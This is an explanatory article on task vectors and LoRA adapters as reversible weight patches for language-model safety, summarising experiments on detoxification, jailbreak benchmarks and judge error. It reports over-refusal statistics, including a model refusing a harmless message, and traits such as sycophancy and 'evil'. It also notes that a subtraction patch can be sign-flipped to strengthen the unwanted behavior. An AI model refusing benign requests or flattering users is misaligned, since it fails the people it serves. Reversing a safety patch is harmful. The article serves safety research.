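# Task vectors and adapters as modular, reversible behavior patches for language models

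## What a weight patch is and how its success is measured

A weight patch is a stored change to the numbers inside a trained language model. Adding the patch changes the model's behavior, and removing it should in principle restore the earlier behavior. Neither step requires retraining. Researchers have built such patches to make models less toxic and to bring back refusals that a model had lost.

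A language model converts text into vectors (lists of numbers), passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by large matrices, whose entries are the model's weights. During training, an optimization program compares the model's predictions with real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Fine-tuning is a much shorter round of the same process that starts from the trained weights and uses a chosen set of examples.

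Suppose users discover, after release, that a model gives dangerous instructions when someone frames the request as a story. The thorough remedy is to retrain the model and ship a new version. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is slow because retraining takes a great deal of computation and data work. Vendors typically issue major versions only once or twice a year, and customers meanwhile run models with known gaps. Fine-tuning the released model takes less work, but it produces another complete model. According to *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and takes up 350 gigabytes, so a hundred fine-tuned versions take up 35 terabytes, even if each makes only a small correction.

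### The task vector

One way out is to keep only the difference. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named that difference a task vector. Start from a base model, meaning the model that will receive the patch, and fine-tune a copy of it. Then subtract the old weights from the new ones, entry by entry:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

Here θ stands for the full list of a model's weights, so τ contains one number per weight. Anyone who has τ can apply it to a model with weights θ by addition:

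θ_new = θ + λτ

The multiplier λ is the scaling coefficient. Adding the task vector to the original base model with λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning changes a toy model's three weights from 0.50, −1.20 and 0.30 to 0.54, −1.25 and 0.30, the task vector is (0.04, −0.05, 0). Subtracting half of that vector from the base gives 0.48, −1.175 and 0.30, which moves the weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

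Subtracting a task vector is called negation, and it is the main reason task vectors matter for safety. If τ comes from training a model to write toxic text, then adding −τ should make the model less toxic. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues used negation to cut the toxic share of GPT-2 Large's output from 4.8% to 0.8%. They chose λ by testing values on held-out data, meaning examples not used in fine-tuning.

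Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), partly explains why arithmetic on weights can produce sensible results. Gradient descent, the basic training rule, moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, the direction in which the error on the training examples grows fastest. After one such step over the whole dataset, the task vector is the negative gradient times the step size. Adding it to the weights therefore lowers the error on the task, and subtracting it raises the error. This equality is only approximate for longer training, and it does not guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities when the vector is added or subtracted.

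The definition also has practical limits. Both models must have the same architecture, or their weights do not line up. And a task vector has as many numbers as the model has weights, so one for GPT-3 would have 175 billion.

### The LoRA adapter, attached or folded in

Hu and colleagues found a far smaller container for the change. Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices beside it. Where the layer used to compute Wx from an input x, it now computes

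h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is a small number that the developer picks. Multiplying by A reduces the k entries of x to r, and multiplying by B expands them to d, the right length to add to Wx. Training adjusts only A and B. B starts at zero, so BA does too, and the patched model begins as an exact copy of the base. *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant, describes this starting point as the usual one. In practice, developers also multiply BA by a fixed factor, α/r, which sets the adapter's strength much as λ does for a task vector.

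A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it needs 4,096 × 16 numbers for B and 16 × 4,096 for A, a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up about a quarter of a megabyte and the matrix about 34 megabytes. For a whole model, Arif and colleagues counted 40.0 million numbers in a rank-16 adapter for Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with roughly seven billion weights, or 0.59% of the model's total. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted only two kinds of matrix, which shrank the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

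The low-rank form limits which changes the developer can make to W. BA is a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, but each of its rows is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows of A, so it cannot represent most possible changes. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that fine-tuning rarely needs the changes this rules out, and on GPT-3 a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried. Crisostomi's analysis supports this, since gradients tend to have a low-rank structure and task vectors inherit it. Arif and colleagues provide a direct check for one safety flaw. Their rank-1 adapter reduced toxicity in Llama-2-7B by 69%, compared with 73% for a rank-16 adapter with 16 times as many parameters. This is one flaw in one fairly small model, but it suggests that a very low rank can be enough for such a patch.

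For the matrix it modifies, BA is a task vector, since it equals the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. The same arithmetic therefore applies, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* that flipping the sign of every number in an adapter leaves its effect unchanged, because (−B)(−A) = BA. To negate an adapter, one flips the sign of B and keeps A.

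An attached adapter remains a separate module and leaves the base weights unchanged. The computer calculates Wx and BAx separately and adds them, so removing the patch means skipping BAx. One copy of the base model can then serve one customer with the adapter and another without it. However, the extra computation takes time. Arif and colleagues measured 24% overhead when running Llama-2-7B with their rank-16 adapter.

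Folding the adapter into the weights removes its overhead. The operator computes W + BA once and replaces W with the result. The model then runs at its original speed, and the adapter is no longer a separate module. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA recovers W. This requires having kept B and A, and rounding can leave small errors in practice, though the subtraction is mathematically exact. A folded-in patch also applies to every user of that copy, so requests that need different adapters cannot easily share a batch.

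Engineers often call this step "merging" the adapter, but model merging usually means something broader. Crisostomi defines it as combining independently trained networks into a single model directly in weight space, without further training data and with little or no optimization. The simplest method adds a scaled sum of task vectors to the base model they share: θ_new = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …). Merging matters for patches when a model has two flaws, or one flaw and a specialization the owner wants to keep. It also risks interference, where one change to the weights weakens the effect of another or damages general ability.

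Subtracting a task vector, attaching an adapter and merging weights all add numbers to a model's weight matrices. They differ mainly in where those numbers come from. To subtract a task vector, a developer first trains a copy of the model to show the unwanted behavior, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model. To make an adapter, a developer trains the correction directly on examples of good answers. Merging uses the weights of other models that already behave as desired.

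### Where the comparison with software holds

Arif and colleagues take the word "patch" from software engineering, where developers ship small fixes between major versions. In their scenario, a vendor sends customers a compact file that corrects a released model on the customers' own machines. Their patch is a learned prefix of 50 artificial word-vectors, about 0.2 million numbers for Llama-2-7B, that goes in front of every input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A LoRA adapter can be distributed the same way, since it is small next to its model, sits in its own file, and can be removed. A full task vector fits the comparison less well because it is as big as the model it corrects.

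Flaws in a language model are harder to locate than bugs in ordinary software. A programmer who fixes a bug can usually point to the faulty line and explain why the corrected line will not fail in the same way, but no line of code corresponds to a model's willingness to explain a crime when the request is presented as fiction. The American research institute RAND, in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, traces many weaknesses of generative AI to the data, the architecture and the training objective, and concludes that many are only partly patchable. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *Why your current cybersecurity policies won't cover you for AI*, summarizes work by the research center CSET and warns that fixing an AI vulnerability may mean retraining the model and taking it offline, which is far more work than downloading an update. Weight patches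 are an attempt to make fixes easier than that, but nobody can read 131,072 numbers and see what they will do, and the weights they modify also serve the model's other abilities, including arithmetic and grammar. The only way to learn what a patch does is therefore to run the patched model and measure its behavior.

### Measuring the target behavior

Evaluation starts with the behavior that the patch should change. If that behavior is complying with harmful requests, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful or adversarial prompts that the model answers harmfully. Arif and colleagues, for instance, sent each of their models 320 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, and used a second model, LlamaGuard-3, to label each answer safe or unsafe.

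The measured success of a patch depends heavily on the choice of prompts. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around a model's safeguards, and report the rate for plain requests separately. Across eight models with downloadable weights, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% on jailbreaks, and for violent crimes it rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. A patch that passes on plain requests may therefore have fixed very little. Some prompts do not belong in the test at all. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticizes an earlier evaluation for counting answers about political activities as successful attacks, although the prompts were not really harmful.

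Then there is the judge, which is normally another language model and makes mistakes. If the true attack success rate is α, and the judge catches a share *t* of the harmful answers but also flags a share *f* of the safe ones, the measured rate is

*t*α + *f*(1 − α)

If a judge has *t* = 90% and *f* = 20%, a patch that lowers the true rate from 40% to 5% lowers the measured rate only from 48% to 23.5%, which makes an excellent patch look mediocre. Real judges can be worse. Against human labels, the set of judges that Maple and colleagues selected missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second figure cannot hold throughout their benchmark, because a judge with that error rate would never report less than about 38%, and Maple and colleagues report 18.65%. The error must depend heavily on the kind of answer. A patch changes the kind of answer a model gives,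 so it may also change *t* and *f*. Using the same prompts and judge before and after patching is necessary but does not fully solve this problem. Some human labeling of both sets of answers would help.

### Control tasks and over-refusal

A patch can also reduce the attack success rate to zero by wrecking the model. As Maple and colleagues put it, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe." Control tasks detect this damage by testing abilities that the patch should leave unchanged, such as answering exam questions or predicting ordinary text.

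Ilharco and colleagues gave an early example when they tried to make CLIP, an image-recognition model, worse at eight specific tasks. Training a small version of CLIP to increase its own error cut average accuracy on those tasks from 48.3% to 2.7%, but it also cut accuracy on the control task, a broad image-recognition test called ImageNet, from 63.4% to 0.25%. Negating task vectors lowered average accuracy on the eight tasks only to 24.0% but left ImageNet accuracy at 60.9%, and only this second edit produced a usable model. Arif and colleagues found a subtler case in Llama-2-7B. A prefix they had trained against gender bias seemed to eliminate toxicity as well, reducing the toxic rate on their test prompts from 100% to zero. However, text quality also deteriorated sharply, and they did not count the result as an improvement.

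Ordinary control tasks still miss one kind of damage. A model can keep its exam scores and yet start to turn away harmless requests because they contain an alarming word, a failure known as over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define the over-refusal rate as the probability that a model refuses a benign prompt, and they measured it beside harmful compliance in 21 models. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused to respond to a message whose writer was simply proud to be Jewish. Four of their models show how far the two rates can come apart on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that test for over-refusal:

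| Model | Complies with harmful prompts | Refuses benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, almost zero, so neither rate can substitute for the other. But this correlation compares different models, whereas a patch changes one model. Within one model, a stronger push toward refusing may well raise both kinds of refusal, so the result does not show that a patch can reduce harmful compliance without affecting refusals.

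Counting refusals is also difficult because many answers fall between refusing and complying, so *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) separates partial refusals from full ones in its benchmark of 580 prompts. Over-refusal still seems easier to measure than harmful compliance. When Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges from different model families, the over-refusal figures stayed highly stable, while the judgments of harmful compliance varied substantially.

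## Subtracting a task vector to weaken an unwanted behavior

To make a language model less toxic by subtraction, a developer first trains a copy of it to be more toxic. Ilharco and colleagues demonstrated this on GPT-2 Large in 2022, and their experiment is still the simplest illustration of the method.

Their bad examples came from Civil Comments, a large collection of reader comments from online platforms, each with a toxicity score between 0 and 1. They kept the comments that scored above 0.8 and fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on them for five epochs, or passes through the data. The fine-tuned copy wrote toxic text 57% of the time. Subtracting the original weights from the copy's weights gave the task vector τ, and they then built a series of candidate models

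θ_new = θ_base − λτ

with λ set to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

A larger λ removes more toxicity but also damages the model more, so the developer needs a rule for when to stop. Ilharco and colleagues used perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 16 equally likely words. The original model had a perplexity of 16.4 on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. They chose the largest λ that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original, so the patched model's perplexity of 16.9 reflects that limit and doesn't show how much detoxification has to raise perplexity.

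Each model wrote 1,000 texts that began with "I don't care if this is controversial", an opening meant to draw out toxic continuations. A classifier called Detoxify scored the texts for toxicity. The original model produced 48 toxic texts (4.8%) and the patched model produced 8 (0.8%).

### How subtraction compared with the alternatives

Ilharco and colleagues tried three other changes to the same model:

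| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

The random vector consisted of random numbers scaled, layer by layer, to the magnitude of the real task vector. It had no effect on toxicity, so the improvement depends on the task vector's direction, not merely on disturbing the weights.

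Fine-tuning on comments with a toxicity below 0.2, the obvious alternative, did worse on both measures. It produced 18 toxic texts against 8 for subtraction, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. Its perplexity of 17.2 also breaks the 0.5-point limit, so its strength was evidently not tuned in the same way. Subtraction therefore seems to have done at least as well as training on inoffensive text.

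Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the model's error on toxic comments. It eliminated toxic texts by destroying the model's ability to write. Detoxify still gave the output an average toxicity score of 0.45, compared with 0.06 for the original model, probably because the classifier couldn't score gibberish meaningfully.

Subtraction worked less well on the smaller GPT-2 models. It cut the share of toxic texts by 83% in GPT-2 Large, 58% in GPT-2 Medium (from 4.3% to 1.8%) and 32% in GPT-2 Small (from 3.7% to 2.5%). This improvement with size may not continue in larger models, since all three have fewer than a billion weights and later results on the much larger Llama-2 were weaker. Even GPT-2 Large still had much room for improvement on the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of openings that tend to provoke toxic text.

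The image experiments were larger and show more clearly how much subtraction harms other abilities. Ilharco and colleagues also edited ViT-L/14, the largest of the three CLIP models they tested. They used the highest λ that kept at least 95% of the original accuracy on ImageNet, the control task. Subtraction lowered average accuracy on the eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, and ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount, but lowered target accuracy only to 60.9%.

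The effect varied widely around the average. Accuracy at reading traffic signs fell from 50.6% to 6.5%, but accuracy at recognizing scenes such as churches and towers fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%. Fine-tuning had improved the first task by 49 points and the second by 14. Across tasks, the more fine-tuning improved a skill, the more subtraction removed it. Ilharco and colleagues suspect that a small gain from fine-tuning leaves the task vector without a clear direction. They count this as a limitation of the method, and it matters for safety because a model that already shows a bad behavior strongly has little left to learn from examples of it. Subtraction is therefore likely to be least effective on the most severe flaws.

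### Why subtraction goes past the base model

Writing out the task vector shows where the patched model lies:

θ_base − λ(θ_fine-tuned − θ_base) = (1 + λ)θ_base − λθ_fine-tuned

With λ = 0.5, the patched model's weights are 1.5 times the base weights minus 0.5 times the toxic model's weights. On a straight line through the base and toxic models, the points between them are blends, and moving from the toxic model toward the base only undoes the toxic training. The patched model is an extrapolation because it lies beyond the base, on the side away from the toxic model. No training run produced those weights, and the method relies on the behavior continuing to weaken there just as it strengthened in the other direction.

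The link between task vectors and gradients gives some reason to expect this. Because τ = −η∇L after one full training step, with step size η and error gradient ∇L, subtracting it gives

θ_base − λτ = θ_base + λη∇L

which is a single step of gradient ascent. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) sets up the result for plain gradient descent. With more epochs, according to Crisostomi, the discrepancy grows with the square of η, but in image experiments the first epoch's gradient still dominated both the length and the direction of the whole path. Ilharco and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so for their models the equation is only a guide.

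Subtraction resembles a step of gradient ascent, but it barely hurt GPT-2 while gradient ascent wrecked it, probably because gradient ascent moves the weights much farther. If the model gives a word probability *p*, the error on that word is −log *p*, and the gradient with respect to the word's raw score has size 1 − *p*. Ordinary training raises *p* toward 1, so the gradient fades and the weights settle. Gradient ascent pushes *p* toward 0, where the gradient stays at full strength and the error can grow without limit. A task vector comes from ordinary training, so it has a modest length, and λ can shorten it further.

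Another image experiment by Ilharco and colleagues supports this explanation. They blended the original CLIP model's weights with those of the model that gradient ascent had ruined. This recovered much of the lost ImageNet accuracy, and the best blends balanced target and control accuracy better than subtraction did. Gradient ascent had apparently found a useful direction but gone much too far along it. For behaviors that a model already shows strongly, Ilharco and colleagues therefore suggest adding a scaled-down gradient-ascent vector instead of subtracting an ordinary one.

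Fine-tuning on good examples raises the probability of the answers in those examples and stops at weights where the developer has measured a low error. Subtracting a task vector only lowers the probability of the bad text. Probabilities must sum to one, so other text becomes more likely, but no example determines which text. This hardly matters for toxicity, where almost any ordinary sentence is an acceptable replacement. It matters more when only a few responses are acceptable, such as when a model should refuse a request and tell the user where to find help.

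### Negating a LoRA adapter

A developer who trains the unwanted behavior into a LoRA adapter has far fewer numbers to store than with a full task vector. The adapter's weight change is the product of two matrices, BA, and negating both would leave it unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues negate only B. To subtract half of the effect, the developer multiplies B by −0.5 and leaves A as it is, because halving both matrices would reduce the effect to a quarter.

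In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on GPT-2 Large, again with Civil Comments. In their setup, the original model wrote toxic text 5.8% of the time, and the toxic adapter raised this to 34.3%. Flipping the sign of both matrices left the rate at 34.3%. Flipping only B lowered it to 0.1%, while perplexity rose from 16.44 to 16.67.

This beat their own repeat of subtraction with a full task vector, which reached 2.0% at a perplexity of 16.94. They suggest that an adapter changes fewer weights and so is less likely to disturb unrelated abilities. That may be right, but the experiment does not isolate this effect because the two runs also differed in other ways. The adapter trained for twice as many epochs at a much higher learning rate, and the perplexity limit allowed them to subtract it at full strength but the full task vector only at λ = 0.5.

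They then turned to Alpaca-LoRA, an adapter that teaches Meta's LLaMA model to follow instructions. Training on raw toxic comments would not have been enough here, because the vector had to capture toxic answers to instructions. Zhang and colleagues therefore took toxic comments from Civil Comments and had ChatGPT invent an instruction that could have prompted each one, which gave them 26,792 pairs. They continued training the Alpaca adapter, θ₁, on these pairs to get a toxic version, θ_toxic, and subtracted only the difference between the two:

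θ_new = θ₁ − λ(θ_toxic − θ₁)

Subtracting the whole toxic adapter would have been a mistake, since it also contains what the model had learned about following instructions.

With λ = 0.4, the share of toxic answers to 100 toxic instructions fell from 20% to 6%, and the average toxicity score fell from 0.321 to 0.158. GPT-4's average helpfulness rating for those answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 6.85 to 7.13. On 100 ordinary instructions, neither model gave a toxic answer, and the helpfulness rating fell from 7.87 to 7.63. Human raters also preferred the detoxified model's answers to toxic instructions, by 36% to 24%, and the original model's answers to ordinary ones, by 31% to 27%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

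The researchers rated the answers themselves, though they saw each pair in random order. With 100 instructions in each group, the small differences in helpfulness mean little, but the drop in toxicity is harder to dismiss. In one case the detoxified model declined to insult someone, which surprised Zhang and colleagues because their instruction data contained nothing similar.

### Task vectors without fine-tuning

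All of these experiments require training a badly behaved model first. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) instead compute a similar vector from the model's activations, the intermediate vectors that pass between its layers. They test the method on three traits: evil, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

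For each trait, Perin and colleagues paired 20 questions with five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question. The model answered every combination ten times, and a second model discarded answers that were incoherent or did not follow the system prompt. They then averaged the activations over each group of answers and subtracted the "discourage" average from the "encourage" average. The difference is a steering vector, *s*. Adding it to the activations while the model runs pushes the output toward the trait.

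A steering vector is not yet a weight patch. It adds the same amount whatever the input, and as *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) points out, the weights cannot absorb a constant offset of this kind. A change ΔW to a weight matrix always acts by multiplying the input. Perin and colleagues get around this with a matrix of rank one:

ΔW = s̄qᵀ

Here s̄ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and *q* is a second vector whose dot product with the input sets the strength of the change. For an input *x*, the matrix adds s̄(qᵀx) to the output, so the change always lies along s̄ but its strength depends on *x*. This is a rank-1 LoRA adapter with B = s̄ and A = qᵀ. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, also describes rank-1 adapters as steering vectors with an input-dependent weight. *WAQS* (2026) classes task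 arithmetic as an input-independent edit, although only the stored numbers are the same for every prompt, and their effect on the output varies with the input.

It remains to choose *q*. Any matrix W can be broken down into a set of perpendicular input directions *vᵢ*, each with a number *σᵢ* for how strongly W amplifies it (the singular value decomposition). If μ is the average input that the matrix receives, then

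q = Σ sign(μᵀvᵢ) σᵢ vᵢ

The signs make every term of qᵀμ positive, so the average input moves toward the trait. The σᵢ give ΔW the same overall size as W, so the developer can set the patch's strength as a fraction of W. Perin and colleagues tried fractions from 1% to 5%.

The guarantee covers only the average input. For example, suppose W multiplies the first coordinate of its input by 3 and the second by 1, and the average input is (2, −1). Then q = (3, −1), and the average input gets a push of 3 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 7. An input of (1, 1) gets a push of only 2, and an input of (−1, 1) gets a push of −4, which is in the wrong direction.

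To suppress a trait, Perin and colleagues subtract the scaled ΔW from one matrix in each of several middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, the patch for the evil trait covers six layers and needs only 49,152 numbers. Because the formula is linear in s̄, patches for different traits can be summed, within limits.

They compared this with ordinary task vectors on two models from 2024, which makes their paper a useful update on the older experiments as well. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100 while system prompts told the patched model to display it:

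| Model and trait | Unpatched | Ordinary task vector subtracted | Training-free vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, evil | 95.4 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 97.5 | 26.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 92.1 | 32.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, evil | 69.9 | 24.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, hallucination | 79.9 | 33.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, sycophancy | 64.7 | 10.5 | 3.1 |

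Subtracting ordinary task vectors still works on these models. It lowered scores by at most 1.3 points on MMLU, a broad exam, and 1.8 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The training-free vectors suppressed every trait more strongly, usually with little or no loss on these tests, although the hallucination patch lowered Qwen's GSM8K score by 5.9 points. The comparison was somewhat uneven. Perin and colleagues describe searching over five strengths for their own method but describe no search for the ordinary task vectors. They also chose all settings by how well each method amplified a trait, then reversed the sign to suppress it.

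The near-zero scores also come from questions and system prompts much like those that produced the vectors. On other tests, scores moved in the right direction but by far less. Llama's sycophancy score fell from 95.3 to 92.1 on questions about language research and from 83.5 to 75.3 on political questions. Its accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, rose from 37.6% to 39.2%. A patch can also change traits it was not meant to target. Subtracting the hallucination vector from Llama cut its evil score from 95.4 to 26.2. Unlike fine-tuning, the method also requires the developer to already know prompts that switch the behavior on and off.

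Perin and colleagues warn that their vectors can amplify traits as well as suppress them. With no prompt asking for evil behavior, Llama's evil score was 0. Adding the training-free vector raised the score to 63.3, and adding the ordinary task vector raised it to 95.6. Anyone who receives a subtraction patch as a separate file can therefore reverse its sign and strengthen the unwanted behavior.

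## Separating the unwanted behavior from general ability before subtracting

A model fine-tuned on toxic comments also learns their grammar, factual content and informal online style, because training adjusts the weights to predict all of the text. Subtracting the resulting task vector can therefore damage general ability. Ilharco and colleagues found little such damage in GPT-2 Large, but later tests on the much larger Llama-2-7B showed a clear loss.

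In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran those tests with two sets of prompts. Subtracting a toxic task vector cut the toxicity score from 51.4 to 17.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, but only from 79.1 to 73.1 on ToxiGen, a collection of about 250,000 machine-generated toxic and harmless statements. The average over four control tasks dropped from 35.9 to 31.5. Most of that loss came from BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, where accuracy fell from 39.0 to 30.1. Accuracy on school math did not fall. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) reprint these figures as the baseline for a method that removes the general part of the task vector before subtracting the rest.

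### Splitting a task vector into shared and unique parts

The method needs a pool of reference task vectors, taken from copies of the same base model that other developers fine-tuned for other purposes. Damirchi and colleagues used models trained on physics problems, clinical notes and questions about the Roman Empire, among others. Whatever the toxic vector shares with the reference vectors is presumably general ability, so the patch should exclude it.

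A task vector contains one matrix T for each weight matrix in the model. The procedure treats each of these separately:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of every vector's matrix, Tᵢ = UᵢΣᵢVᵢᵀ. The columns of Uᵢ are perpendicular directions that together span every output Tᵢ can produce.
2. Form the projection Pᵢ = UᵢUᵢᵀ. Multiplying by Pᵢ keeps whatever lies along those directions and discards the rest.
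3. Multiply the projections together and find the eigenvectors of the product, the directions that it only stretches or shrinks. The eigenvalue is the stretching factor. A direction that all the matrices share has eigenvalue 1, and a direction that is perpendicular to one of them disappears.
4. Collect the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.85 as the columns of a matrix Z. The shared part of the toxic matrix is ZZᵀT.
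5. Subtract only the remainder, the unique part, from the model's weights:

W_new = W_base − λ(T − ZZᵀT)

For example, suppose the toxic matrix has rows (3, 1) and (4, 2), and a reference matrix has rows (5, 2) and (0, 0). The toxic matrix can change both output coordinates, so its projection keeps both. The reference matrix can change only the first, so its projection removes the second. The product of the two projections also removes the second coordinate, so the direction (1, 0) has eigenvalue 1 and (0, 1) has eigenvalue 0. The shared part of the toxic matrix therefore has rows (3, 1) and (0, 0), and the unique part has rows (0, 0) and (4, 2). Subtracting the unique part changes only the second output coordinate, while plain negation would change both.

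Real task vectors rarely align this exactly, so the threshold is 0.85 rather than 1. If two matrices have one output direction each, the eigenvalue is the squared cosine of the angle between those directions. A threshold of 0.85 corresponds to about 23°, and directions closer than that count as shared. At 30° the eigenvalue is 0.75, so the whole toxic direction counts as unique, even though it has a large component along the reference direction.

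The projection also discards nothing when a square matrix has full rank, because the matrix's outputs then span the whole space and UUᵀ is the identity. A fully fine-tuned reference, such as Meta's chat version of Llama-2, probably differs from the base in every direction, so by this definition it would share everything with the toxic vector. A working implementation presumably drops the weakest directions before projecting, but Damirchi and colleagues name the eigenvalue threshold as the method's only setting.

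### Results on Llama-2-7B

Damirchi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on toxic examples from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, which gave them two toxic vectors and so two patches. They removed the shared parts iteratively, working through the reference models. They report seven reference models in the main text but list ten in the appendix.

The table compares their results with those of three alternatives from Wang and colleagues: plain negation, a probe-guided edit, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

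| Version of Llama-2-7B | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Control average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole task vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| DPO | 68.7 | 8.50 | 35.6 |
| Probe-guided edit | 39.9 | 5.17 | 34.9 |
| Unique parts subtracted (two patches) | 32.1 | 5.90 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

The last row has two control averages because it describes two models, one for each toxic vector. Each toxicity score appears to come from the patch trained on the matching dataset. The table does not show whether the ToxiGen patch also helps on RealToxicityPrompts, or what happens to a model that receives both patches.

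The "47% toxicity reduction" in the abstract matches the drop on ToxiGen from 79.1 to 32.1, which is 47 points, or 59% in relative terms.

Both patches preserve far more general ability than plain negation did, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the decomposition. Damirchi and colleagues trained their toxic vectors on the same two datasets that supplied the tests, and they copied the plain-negation scores from the earlier paper. A fair comparison would have subtracted their own toxic vectors whole, but they do not report one. The comparison with the probe-guided edit is also uneven, because that edit's data came from Jigsaw, a separate collection of comments. The edit was a single patch that did well on both tests, so it may still be the more general correction despite its slightly worse ToxiGen score.

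Varying the reference pool gives better evidence because the toxic vector stays the same. With only two references, Llama-2-Chat and an "uncensored" version of it, control scores fell fastest as λ increased. Larger pools slowed the decline, and the full pool gave the best balance. Setting the threshold too high left general directions in the unique part, and control scores fell sharply under strong negation. At a threshold of 0.8, control scores held steady, but more toxicity remained even with λ between 4.5 and 5. These λ values are far above the GPT-2 experiments' maximum of 1, probably because removing the shared part leaves a much shorter vector.

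### Locating the behavior with a probe

Wang and colleagues looked for toxicity in the model's activations, without using other fine-tuned models. They ran labeled comments through Llama-2-7B and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. The probe classified 89.75% of the test comments correctly. Its weights form a vector *w* of 4,096 numbers that points toward toxic activations.

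They then edited the gate matrices, which sit in the feed-forward part of each layer. Each row of a gate matrix controls one neuron, which activates when the row's dot product with the incoming activation *x* is high enough. They picked the 16,384 rows, out of 352,256, that pointed most directly away from *w*. These neurons normally stay inactive while the model writes toxic text. Adding α*w* to their rows activates them then, which pushes the layer's output away from toxicity.

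This adds α(*w*·*x*) to the neuron's input. Wang and colleagues found that the average activation for control tasks such as school math was nearly perpendicular to *w*, so the added term was close to zero. They attribute the small loss of general ability to this.

The edit to each layer is α*sw*ᵀ, where *s* has a 1 for every selected row and a 0 elsewhere, so it is a rank-one patch, like the training-free vectors of Perin and colleagues. A developer could store the patch as one vector and a list of rows, and subtract it later.

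Two of their checks also help interpret plain negation. Replacing *w* with a random vector had little effect on ToxiGen (76.9) and a modest one on RealToxicityPrompts (41.2). Adding the real *w* to random rows cut the RealToxicityPrompts score to 15.0 but left ToxiGen at 74.5, which is almost the same pattern as plain negation. RealToxicityPrompts seems to be the much easier test, and a patch that succeeds only there may be quite crude.

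The probe-guided edit worked about as well on Mistral-7B, where the ToxiGen score fell from 83.1 to 32.5. On Llama-2-70B, which is ten times the size of the main test model, the score fell only from 84.2 to 67.7. Llama-2-Chat refused 64.6% of jailbreak prompts before the edit and 77.4% after it, compared with 64.0% after subtracting a task vector. These models all date from 2023, and Damirchi and colleagues tested their language patch only on Llama-2-7B, so these results don't show whether either method works on current models.

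### Extraction, projection and sign agreement

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, use a single reference, an "expert" LoRA adapter trained on ordinary instructions. They also train an "anti-expert" adapter on toxic or untruthful answers and compare the two adapters' weight changes row by row. For each pair of rows, they scale both to length 1 and add them, which gives a direction midway between the two. They treat the part of the anti-expert's row along this direction as general ability and subtract only the rest from the model.

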